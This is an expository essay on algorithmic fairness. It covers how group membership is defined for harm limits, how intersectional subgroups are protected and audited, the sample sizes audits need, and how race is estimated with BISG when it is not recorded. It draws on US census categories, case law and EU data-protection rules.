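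The critique also implies that a membership function is only a rough indicator of social position. The same entry in a race column can mean different things in two countries, or in one country fifty years apart, so a designer who reuses a column should check that it still identifies people in the position that justified the limit. Different positions can also justify different limits.

In defense of causal methods, Pearl argues that a counterfactual can make sense even if nobody could carry out the change it describes. Clark and Madelyn Glymour also defended causal talk in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that some changes destroy the thing under study, just as a water molecule is no longer water if it loses a hydrogen atom.

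Hanna and colleagues describe a compromise from Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a "bundle of sticks". A researcher can vary some of these elements separately, such as the name on a job application. This approach suits harm limits because a designer often needs to know only which element the harm is tied to, such as a name, an accent or an address.

Hanna and colleagues want to keep racial categories. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to let an algorithm derive race-like groups from patterns of segregation. They argue that race already shapes how people and institutions behave, and that groups that fit housing data may make no sense in a court or a hiring office. Their position also seems right for harm limits, because dropping the categories would leave the unequal treatment in place and remove a means of measuring it.

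### Official categories that move

The US government's racial categories show how much recorded membership depends on administrative decisions. OMB, the White House budget office that sets them, calls them a "sociopolitical construct" with no biological or genetic basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces their history. The 1977 version had four races and a separate question on Hispanic origin. It classified people of mixed background by perceived membership, which it called "recognition in his community". The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method and split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two. In March 2024, OMB merged race and ethnicity into a single question and added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category.

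Leila's recorded race would change under the new question even though she has not changed. The same policy could also go from meeting a limit to breaking it. Suppose the benefits office used the American categories, and 400 of its claimants counted as white under the old ones, including 40 of Middle Eastern origin. The system checks 30 of those 40 and 36 of the other 360. The average for the white group is then 8.25 days, below the limit of 10. Under the 2024 categories, the Middle Eastern claimants are a separate group, with an average of 37.5 days.

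The 2024 categories remain in effect, but the government is delaying their adoption and may replace them. OMB (2025) confirmed that the categories still applied but moved two deadlines, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans. Agencies must update existing data collections by 28 September 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. The Census Bureau has dropped the new categories from the 2027 edition of its American Community Survey, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports.

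In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity at all, and officials had already been reconsidering the 2024 categories, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), says that the count "should be colorblind". Public comment closed on 2 November, and the bureau must send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). Because federal categories may change again, a designer who relies on them should record which version each label came from.

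### Membership that the system can change

Satija and colleagues keep group membership fixed throughout an episode (one complete run of decisions). Eaton and colleagues use a state-based definition, so a person can enter or leave a group as their situation changes. This matters for groups such as people who are ill or in debt, because the system's own decisions can put people in them.

If s_t is the state at step t, the designer can count harm in either of two ways:

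by starting membership: sum over t of g(s_0) × c(s_t, a_t)

by current membership: sum over t of g(s_t) × c(s_t, a_t)

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants start in debt, and the system checks 20 of them. Those 20 lose 1,000 days of payment in total, so the group average is exactly 10 days. The system also checks 50 people who were not in debt at the start, and each falls into debt after 20 days without payment. If the group includes only people who started in debt, none of these 50 people's losses count and the average stays at 10. If it includes anyone currently in debt, the last 30 days of each of their checks count, which adds 1,500 days. The total is then 2,500 days, and dividing it by the original 100 members gives an average of 25.

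The divisor needs care. If the 50 people fall into debt only after 45 days, they add just 250 days. Dividing the new total of 1,250 by all 150 people who have been in debt gives an average of 8.3, so the system appears to have improved matters by pushing 50 people into debt. Keeping the divisor at 100 gives 12.5 and avoids this. (A system can also meet a limit by moving people out of a group.)

Neither method counts the days that drive someone into debt, because they fall before the person joins the group. A designer who wants to prevent people from falling into debt needs a separate limit on how many enter the group. The choice between starting and current membership again depends on how the harm arises. Starting membership suits a system that might single out people who were in debt when they applied. Current membership is better if the concern is that a lost day does more damage to someone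 already in debt. To use starting membership in Eaton and colleagues' framework, the designer can store the original label in the state.

A person's age changes over a long episode regardless of the policy, but a policy may affect the race people report. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who became unemployed or went to prison were more likely to change the race they reported in surveys. A lending or policing system that causes such setbacks could therefore alter its own data on group membership, even if everyone answers honestly.

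### Degrees of membership

Some characteristics come in degrees. A claimant may read English well, with difficulty or not at all, and skin tone has no natural boundary. Hanna and colleagues note that the facial-analysis study *Gender Shades* used skin tone because racial labels are unstable, but that it did not treat gender similarly. A graded membership function can assign each person any value from 0 to 1, and the sum of these values then replaces the head count n_g.

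Fractions can also express uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give each person a set of weights, each an estimated probability of belonging to one of the true groups. A weight of 0.5 then means that the person has an estimated even chance of being a member, and better information would move it towards 0 or 1. Better information would not move a halting reader's 0.5, because it describes partial membership. Someone who ticks two boxes on the 2024 race question, by contrast, can be a full member of both groups.

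Graded membership can leave partial members poorly protected. Suppose 20 claimants cannot read English at all and have a weight of 1, while 100 read it with slight difficulty and have a weight of 0.2. The weights add up to 40, so a limit of 10 days per member allows 400 weighted days. A 50-day check on a partial member counts as only 10 weighted days, so the system can make 40 such checks, and the 100 partial members lose an average of 20 days each. Two nested groups, one for the 20 and one for all 120, would prevent this. With a 10-day limit on each group, the system could make at most 24 checks across the larger one.

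### People who appear in no record

A benefits check also harms people who never made a claim, such as the claimant's children. If the claim lists them, the designer can count a check on a parent of three as a loss to four people and set a limit on harm to children. Other systems hold no information about the people they affect. A navigation service that sends lorries down a residential street has accounts for the drivers but not for the residents.

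Eaton and colleagues' framework offers a way to include them, because a state can stand for a neighbourhood and carry a description of its population. Let m_g(s) be the number of members of group g who live in place s, and N_g the number across all places. The average harm is then

J_g(π) = (expected sum of m_g(s) × c(s, a)) / N_g

where c(s, a) is the harm to each resident. Suppose 1,000 lorries a day must use one of two streets, and each lorry disturbs everyone on its street once. One street has 150 residents over 65 and the other has 50. If all the lorries take the first street, the 200 older residents suffer an average of 750 disturbances a day. A cap of 500 would force the service to send at least half the lorries down the other street.

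This method needs population counts for small areas, which usually come from a census. If the 2030 census omits race, American designers will find it harder to set harm limits for racial groups. The method also assumes that everyone in a place suffers equally, so it doesn't account for residents who work nights and sleep during the day.

People discouraged from using a system are harder to include. Airbnb's success rate covers guests who click "Reserve", so someone who gave up after several refusals no longer lowers it. No state in the system represents that person, and the company would have to survey people who don't use the site to learn how many have given up.

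## Intersectional subgroups

Average harm to women and to older people can stay within each group's limit while harm to older women exceeds both, because other members of each group can bring the averages down. A version of this problem arose in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), in which Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors over its "last hired, first fired" layoffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, and it suggested that the plaintiffs take their race claim to another pending lawsuit. It would not let them combine the two claims into a "super-remedy", and warned that creating protected groups by "permutation and combination" could open a Pandora's box. An appeals court affirmed the decision in part in *DeGraffenreid v. General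 Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*.

General Motors hired no Black women until 1964, although it already employed white women. All the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoff. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the article that made "intersectionality" a legal term, argued that the court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men. On those definitions, the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. Crenshaw also noted that courts did not object when white men's claims of reverse discrimination combined race and sex. Other courts were more receptive to Black women's claims, and in 1980 a federal appeals court held that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group.

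### The four-cell example

The same gap can open in the benefits example. Suppose now that the 1,000 claimants divide evenly into younger men, older men, younger women and older women, with 250 in each cell. The system again makes 200 checks, each costing the claimant 50 days of payment. It checks 20 younger men, 80 older men, 80 younger women and 20 older women. The average losses in days are:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
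|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Women | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Both sexes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Men, women, younger people and older people each lose 10 days on average, so the system meets all four single-attribute limits. But half the population belongs to a subgroup, defined by both sex and age, that loses 16 days.

Adjusting the four multipliers cannot target this pattern. A check on an older man incurs the penalties for men and older people, and a check on a younger woman incurs those for women and younger people. Together, these two checks incur all four penalties, as do a check on a younger man and a check on an older woman. Any increase in the total penalty for the two harmed cells therefore comes with an equal increase for the two spared ones. Single-attribute multipliers can express only a sum, but Crenshaw wrote that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism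 and sexism".

If each cell has its own 10-day limit, the system can make at most 50 checks in any cell, so it must move 60 of the 160 checks on older men and younger women to other cells or drop them. The limits for men, women, younger people and older people are then redundant, since each of those groups consists of two cells that both comply.

More attributes leave more room for concentrated harm. If disability is added as a third attribute, and half of each existing cell is disabled, there are eight cells of 125 people. The system could make disabled older women and non-disabled younger men lose 40 days each and everyone else lose none, and all six single-attribute groups would still average 10. Limits on groups defined by every pair of attributes would prevent this, because disabled women would average 20 days. But harm can also be concentrated in ways that those limits miss. If people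 with an odd number of the three characteristics (female, older, disabled) lose 20 days each and the rest lose none, every group defined by two attributes averages exactly 10.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one side. Their example is a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women but no Black women or white men. In a population split evenly by race and sex, it still accepts half of each race and half of each sex. Such a result can occur without anyone intending it, and they found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning to real data.

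Their remedy is to apply the constraint to every subgroup in a large family, G, containing all the groups that a certain kind of rule can define from the protected attributes. The rules might be conjunctions, such as "female and over 65 and disabled", or weighted scores with a cutoff. The family needs some structure because, if it included every possible subset, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, and the constraint would amount to a limit for each person.

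Their constraint is a parity constraint. For a group g,

α(g) × |rate(g) − overall rate| ≤ γ

where α(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. The rate can be the share of people whom the classifier flags. It can also be the false positive rate, which in the benefits example is the share of people with sound claims whom the system checks anyway. In that case α(g) counts only group members with sound claims.

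### The learner and the auditor

The Lagrangian method needs a multiplier for each group, which is impractical when there are trillions of groups. Kearns and colleagues avoid the list by treating training as a game between two algorithms. The Learner chooses classifiers, and the Auditor chooses which subgroup to penalise:

1. The Learner trains a classifier to minimise its errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
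2. The Auditor looks at the mixture of all the Learner's past classifiers and searches G for the subgroup with the largest violation.
3. If that violation exceeds γ, the Auditor puts a penalty of fixed size C on that subgroup alone. Otherwise it adds no penalty.
4. The two repeat these steps, and the final product is the mixture, which picks one of the past classifiers at random for each decision.

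This scheme is called fictitious play. It eventually approaches the best fair mixture, but nobody has proved that it always does so quickly. Kearns and colleagues also give a version in which the Learner adds random noise to its choices. That version needs only polynomially many steps to reach an error within ν of the best possible and violations that exceed the tolerance by at most a small multiple of ν. The proof assumes that both players can solve their search problems perfectly.

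One test of fictitious play used data on 1,994 American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The subgroups were all those that could be defined by a weighted score of 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained mixtures ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation, so complete subgroup parity lost half of the model's improvement over always predicting "low crime". The runs took thousands of rounds to settle.

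These results are better than the theory guarantees. With the chosen penalty size, C = 10, the theorem allows violations to exceed the tolerance by at least 0.1, more than three times the largest tolerance tested. All the measurements come from the training data, so they show that the game can reach an interesting compromise, but not that the protection carries over to new communities.

### Why auditing is hard

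The Auditor's search is the difficult part. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a family of rules, none of which has to fit the labels well. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, the algorithm must find one that beats a coin toss by at least some smaller margin.

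Suppose a system checks 500 of 1,000 people, including 160 of the 200 members of some subgroup. The subgroup has a share of 0.2 and a rate 0.3 above the overall rate, so its violation is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Guessing "checked" for members and "not checked" for everyone else is right for 160 members and 460 of the 800 others, or 62% of the time. Membership in an unfairly treated subgroup therefore predicts the system's decisions. Conversely, anyone who can predict the decisions from protected attributes alone has found a subgroup, or its complement, that the system treats differently.

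Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem for every dataset, even for simple conjunctions. The difficulty is computational, since the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Each yes-or-no attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so ten attributes produce 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions, which a laptop can check in full, while thirty produce about 200 trillion.

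The equivalence is also encouraging, because ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can use them to search for mistreated subgroups. Finding one proves a violation, which anyone can confirm by measuring the subgroup's rate, but finding none doesn't rule out a violation, because the method may have been too weak to detect it.

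### What weighting by size does to small subgroups

The factor α(g) relaxes the constraint for small subgroups. Kearns and colleagues include it because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate accurately. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that it lowers the standard for the people fairness rules are supposed to protect. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large under the same tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even the largest possible gap, 1, satisfies the constraint.

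The same happens if a designer applies the weighting to a harm limit. Suppose a group's average excess over 10 days, multiplied by the group's share of the 1,000 claimants, can be at most half a day. A group of 500 can then average 11 days, but a group of 12 can average 50, so the system can check every member of the smaller group.

Himmelreich and colleagues also point out a bad incentive. Suppose a model is right for 15% of one group and 85% of people overall. If the group supplies 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group, so that it supplies 20%, the gap rises to 0.14 and the model may fail a test it passed before. A developer could therefore pass by keeping the group's share of the data small. Taking population shares from a census instead of the dataset would remove this incentive, but groups that are small in the population would still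 be weakly protected.

Their objection seems right about which standard should apply, but Kearns and colleagues are right about what the evidence can show. A benefits office can promise a group of 12 people the same 10-day limit as everyone else, but it cannot tell from one round of claims whether it has kept that promise.

### Intersections in reinforcement learning

Eaton and colleagues extended the game to systems that make sequences of decisions, with a reinforcement learning algorithm as the Learner and a regulator as the Auditor. In each round, the regulator finds the group whose total reward falls furthest short of its floor and gives that group's reward more weight. The Learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new rewards. The result is again a mixture, this time of policies.

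The guarantees assume two oracles, meaning subroutines that solve part of the problem. One finds the best policy for a single reward. The other takes a numerical weight for each state and finds the group with the lowest total. Given both, and a system with few enough states to list, the method gets close to the best constrained mixture in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups adds few rounds. The number of rounds the proof requires also grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 64.

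For systems with too many states to list, Eaton and colleagues need a small set of test states such that any two groups differ on at least one of them. Groups formed by combining d yes-or-no attributes have such a set, with only d test states, so the theorem covers the intersections that matter most here. For other families of groups, they use fictitious play instead, with no guarantee of speed. The method also relies on a group-finding oracle, which for conjunctions has to do much the same search as the Auditor, and that search can be intractable in the worst case.

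A designer who wants caps on harm per member can use this machinery with one change. The limit J_g ≤ d holds exactly when

Σ_{i∈g} (h_i − d) ≤ 0

where h_i is the expected harm to person i. Each person contributes their own harm minus the limit, and the regulator looks for the group with the largest sum. But this sum is a total, so it brings weighting by size back in. A group of 250 people who average 11 days has an excess of 250 days, while ten people who average 30 days have an excess of only 200. The regulator would act on the large group first, and if training stops once every excess is below some tolerance, the ten people may never get their penalty. To protect them, the designer has to check small groups separately, using the excess per member.

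Despite the paper's title, its network experiment did not test intersections. Eaton and colleagues sorted the network's points into three groups by their number of outgoing connections, so no point belonged to two groups. Without constraints, the best policy went to a well-connected point and stayed there, giving one group 0.3 per step and the others almost nothing. With a floor of 0.04 per step, fictitious play brought all three groups above the floor within a few rounds. Raising the floor made the groups more equal but lowered the total. These results are good evidence that the game works for a handful of groups, but the support for using it on thousands of overlapping groups still comes from the theorems.

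### Constraints that multiply with the cells

A designer can write a constraint for every cell instead of searching for the worst subgroup. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. Reward models predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Choi and colleagues want the model to match people's preferences about equally well for every demographic group.

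The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values each attribute can take, so three genders and three employment statuses make nine cells. Comparing every pair of cells would take 36 comparisons, so Choi and colleagues compare each cell only with a reference cell. That leaves eight comparisons, each with an upper and a lower bound, for 16 constraints. In general, p cells need 2(p − 1) constraints for the simplest kind of parity and twice as many for a version that treats correct and incorrect predictions separately. The number of constraints grows linearly with p, as Choi and colleagues note, but p grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, which need 2,046 constraints for the simplest kind of parity.

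Comparing each cell only with a reference loosens the guarantee, because two cells that differ from the reference by the permitted margin in opposite directions differ from each other by twice that margin. Caps on harm avoid this problem because they compare each cell with a number rather than with another cell. They also need only one constraint per cell.

Choi and colleagues guarantee parity up to an error with three parts. The first comes from imperfect training in each round. The second shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but in their proof it also grows with the square root of the number of constraints, so a designer who doubles the constraints has to double the rounds to keep it the same. More computing can reduce both of these parts. The third depends on the size of the smallest group, and only more data can reduce it.

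Their method cut the bias score of Google's small Gemma-2 model from 14.7 to 6.8 on a test of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. These are averages for the whole test, so a model could achieve them and still do badly on questions about, say, older disabled women.

### How many people each limit needs

The dependence on the smallest group follows from a standard calculation. Scale the harm so that it runs from 0 to 1, and take a random sample of n people from one group. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the sample average missing the true average by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With |G| groups, the chance of missing in at least one of them is at most |G| times as large. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

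n ≥ ln(2|G|/δ) / (2ε²)

for each group. Let ε and δ both be 0.05. On the benefits example's 50-day scale, that means estimating every average to within 2.5 days, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. One group needs about 740 people. For 1,024 groups the figure is about 2,100 people in each, less than three times as many.

The number of groups therefore matters much less than their size. If the 1,024 cells were equally common, a designer would need about 2.2 million people. If the rarest cell contained one person in 10,000, a random sample would need about 21 million people to include enough from that cell. Britain's benefits department paid 1.4 million advances in a year, which would be too few even if they were spread evenly, at fewer than 1,400 per cell.

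Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for harms that vary as much as possible. If every member has a one-in-five chance of a check, the usual normal approximation requires about 250 people when there is one group and about 1,050 per group when there are 1,024. An office that records every lost day knows exactly how much harm it has already done, but it still has to estimate the policy's expected harm to judge whether a bad year was due to chance.

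In the four-cell example, 250 people per cell are just enough to distinguish the harm from chance. With four groups and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 5 days, and the harmed cells are 6 days over the limit. With 100 people per cell, the margin would be 8 days, and the same pattern could be due to chance.

A plaintiff whom Crenshaw discusses lost because of the same arithmetic. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of the relevant supervisory posts during the period. The appeal court observed that promoting just two more of them to supervisor would have brought the group up to the expected number, and it declined to find a disparate impact. When an employer promotes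 very few members of a group, the small numbers can make discrimination impossible to prove.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) suggests stating this limitation openly. Ferrara uses a statistical test for large subgroups and a Bayesian method for small ones, and calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a subgroup of each size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot reveal them. Marking this zone in an audit report would stop readers from assuming that there is no violation just because the audit found none.

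### Choosing which intersections to limit

In a European example, Himmelreich and colleagues combine three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities to get 2,592 subgroups, before counting age. A designer could not justify each of these separately, and most would contain too few people to measure. The court in *DeGraffenreid* reasonably worried about creating protected groups through permutation and combination. But the plaintiffs had asked for protection for one group with a documented history, and a designer can likewise select particular subgroups on that basis.

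The reasons for giving a single-attribute group its own limit also apply to combinations of attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues cite evidence of discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of North African descent in the job market. There is an obvious reason to set a limit for Hungarian Roma in a Budapest landlord's screening tool, but not for most of the other 2,591 combinations.

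It also helps to ask whether a subgroup's harm is more than the sum of the harms associated with each attribute. Suppose younger men lose 4 days, older men and younger women 8, and older women 12. Women and older people both average 10, so the single-attribute limits are met even though older women exceed the limit. Stricter limits for women and for older people would probably be enough, since a check on an older woman carries both penalties. In the four-cell example, such limits would also cut checks on the spared cells, and only limits for the cells themselves address the problem directly.

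An Auditor that searches thousands of combinations can suggest candidate subgroups that nobody would have thought of, but someone still has to judge them. A subgroup defined by a weighted score over 18 attributes is an algorithmic group, like the dog owners, and the designer should both confirm its losses on new data and look for their cause. A tail average limits harm to the worst-affected people whoever they are, so it gives some protection to subgroups that never make the list.

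A mechanical rule for combining attributes can deny a subgroup the protection given to the larger group it belongs to. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, Facebook's 2017 hate speech policy protected a group only if every attribute defining it was protected. Race and sex were protected attributes but age was not, so the policy protected white men but not Black children, as a ProPublica headline put it. Harm limits avoid this mistake because harm to Black children still counts towards the limit for Black people, but this protection is weak, and intersectional limits are supposed to improve it.

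The data on a small subgroup may be inconclusive, so the designer must decide what to presume in that case. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests, both of which check that every group gets at least an acceptable minimum, not that all groups fare the same. The "optimist" presumes that the system is fair until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair. Adapted to a harm limit of 10 days, the optimist's test is whether a group's harm is clearly above the limit, and the pessimist's is whether it is clearly below.

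Suppose the system checks eight claimants in a subgroup of 25, and the average loss across all 25 is 16 days. With so few people, the plausible range for that average runs from about 8 to 24 days. The limit falls within that range, so we can't tell from the data whether the system broke it. For a subgroup of 250 with the same average, the range is 14 to 18 days, which is entirely above the limit and shows a breach.

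The pessimist's test protects small groups, but it can reduce the number of checks the system makes. For a group of 25, the system could make no more than two checks before the upper end of the range passed 10 days. One such group would displace very few checks, but if the designer divided all 1,000 claimants into 40 groups of 25, the system could make only 80 checks instead of 200. This is a strong practical reason to list a few well-chosen intersections rather than all of them.

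The pessimist's test also gives an office a reason to collect more data, because a narrower range makes compliance easier to show. The optimist's test could discourage collection, since a system can pass more easily when there is less data about it. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both scores tended to rise as they added data, mainly because the models improved. This eases the concern for models that learn from the extra data, but under the optimist's test, a benefits office that already suspects a problem would still have a reason not to investigate.

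### Laws on combined characteristics

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021, required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool and to publish a summary of the audit. The city's 2023 rules required auditors to compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An audit like this would have given the *DeGraffenreid* plaintiffs a separate figure for Black women. But the law set no maximum disparity, so a tool with large disparities could still comply, and the required categories left out age and disability.

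The rules also let auditors exclude from the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense for an employer with 1,000 applicants, where 2% is 20 people. With a million applicants, 2% is 20,000 people, more than nine times the number the sample-size formula requires for each of 1,024 groups. A minimum number of people would have been a better rule than a minimum share.

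Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would let people claim for worse treatment because of a combination of two characteristics, without having to prove a case on either alone. The section needed a separate government order to come into force, and in March 2011 the government announced that it would not make one.

The section's wording also shows how hard it is to define intersectional harm. It compares the claimant with someone who has neither of the two characteristics. It would compare an older woman with a younger man, which works well if disadvantages add up. In the four-cell example, though, it would compare an older man with a younger woman. Both lose 16 days on average, so the comparison would find no difference.

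## Estimating membership when it is not recorded

A benefits office usually knows how old its claimants are, but it may have no record of their race, religion or sexual orientation. If a harm limit applies to a group defined by one of these traits, someone must estimate who belongs to it. Errors in these estimates affect some people more than others, and they can make a system that breaks a limit appear to meet it.

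### Why the data are missing

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars most American lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because they must collect data on race, ethnicity and sex. Any creditor may also ask in order to test its own compliance with the law, but applicants can refuse to answer. Age is not on the list, so a car lender can identify the over-65s from its own forms but has to estimate which borrowers are Black. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test from credit regulation did not change these restrictions, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

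The ban is meant to stop lenders from using information they should ignore. It worked better when loan officers decided from paper forms. A model can infer much of that information from an address, so the ban then mainly hinders lenders who want to check for discrimination.

Even where asking is legal, people may not answer. Suppose 200 claimants are disabled, but only 120 say so on the form. Those 120 lose an average of 8 days of payment. The other 80 lose an average of 16, perhaps because the system flags incomplete forms. The average for all 200 is 11.2 days, over the 10-day limit, but the office would calculate an average of 8 from its records.

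People also have reason to fear a register of group membership. Before the Second World War, Dutch population records included religion, which the German occupiers later used to find Jews. An office that never collects such data cannot leak it or hand it to a hostile government.

### What European law now allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. According to an annotated edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these categories cover data on race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. Age and sex are not special categories.

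Guessing a person's group can still fall under the prohibition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the special-category rules applied.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the firms that develop them, process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that paragraph on 27 July 2026 with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The new article still covers providers of high-risk systems, and it adds deployers, the organisations that use those systems, as well as the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

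When a European benefits office buys a high-risk system from a supplier, the office's choices may be what causes the harm, but the old exception covered only the supplier. The new exception, in Article 4a, covers both. It is also available sooner, because Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies, whereas the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028.

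The conditions remain strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data where possible, control access, and record why the processing was necessary. It may not share the data with any other party, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised limiting the exception to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text applies that test to everyone.

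These conditions suit an audit better than a harm limit. A limit needs group labels for as long as the system runs, but the office must delete its labels once it has corrected the bias. The office could argue that it should keep them because a system that keeps learning can keep producing new bias. Article 4a gives this argument some support because it specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A regulator might still expect the office to delete the labels as soon as the group's average falls below the limit. The rule against sharing may also make it hard to copy Airbnb's use of an outside partner to assign perceived race. And the extended permission doesn't require the office to look for bias.

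### Surname and neighbourhood

The most common way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. Health researchers published it in 2009. Meta uses it to estimate the race of people who see housing advertisements, as Imana, Shen and colleagues describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the regulator applied it to lenders who could not ask people their race.

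The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

The first term comes from a census list that gives the racial make-up of people with each surname. The second is the share of each race's national population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

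On the surname list that the CFPB used, 73% of people named Smith were non-Hispanic white, about 22% were Black and the remaining 5% belonged to other groups. Suppose someone named Smith lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are white, 700 are Black and 100 belong to other groups. Suppose also, to keep the numbers round, that the country has 150 million white adults, 30 million Black adults and 50 million others.

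| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Smiths | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Group members living in this neighbourhood, per million nationally | 1.33 | 23.33 | 2.00 |
| Product | 0.97 | 5.13 | 0.10 |
| Product divided by the total, 6.21 | 15.7% | 82.7% | 1.6% |

The address raises the probability that this Smith is Black from 22% to 83%. This is higher than the neighbourhood's 70% Black share because Smith is a more common surname among Black Americans than among Americans in general. In a neighbourhood with 900 white adults, 50 Black adults and 50 others, the probability for a Smith is only 8%, so BISG will usually be wrong about a Black Smith who lives there.

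Surnames can be more informative than this. BISG gives a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, in Santa Monica, California, an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of one race, which is often false. BISG puts Patels and Nguyens in one Asian category, although Indian and Vietnamese Americans tend to live in different places. It therefore treats living in a mainly Indian neighbourhood as equally strong evidence that a Nguyen or a Patel is Asian. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who used voter files to count surnames and locations together.

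Some people get no estimate, and others cannot be classified correctly. The CFPB's surname list covered about 90% of the population, and the agency dropped everyone else from its analysis. The method's six categories followed the 1997 federal definitions, so it could not identify Leila, the tenant with Lebanese parents, as Middle Eastern.

### First names and conversations

An extension of BISG can refine the estimate by multiplying each product by the share of that race's members who have the person's first name, then rescaling again. Suppose the Smith in the mostly Black neighbourhood has a first name that is five times as common among white people as among people of other races. The probability of being Black then falls from 83% to 51%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that this version assumes first name, surname and address are unrelated within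 each race. The assumption fails when parents choose a first name to go with a surname.

Companies estimate other characteristics in similar ways. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025).

Language models can also infer characteristics from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones can probably do better.

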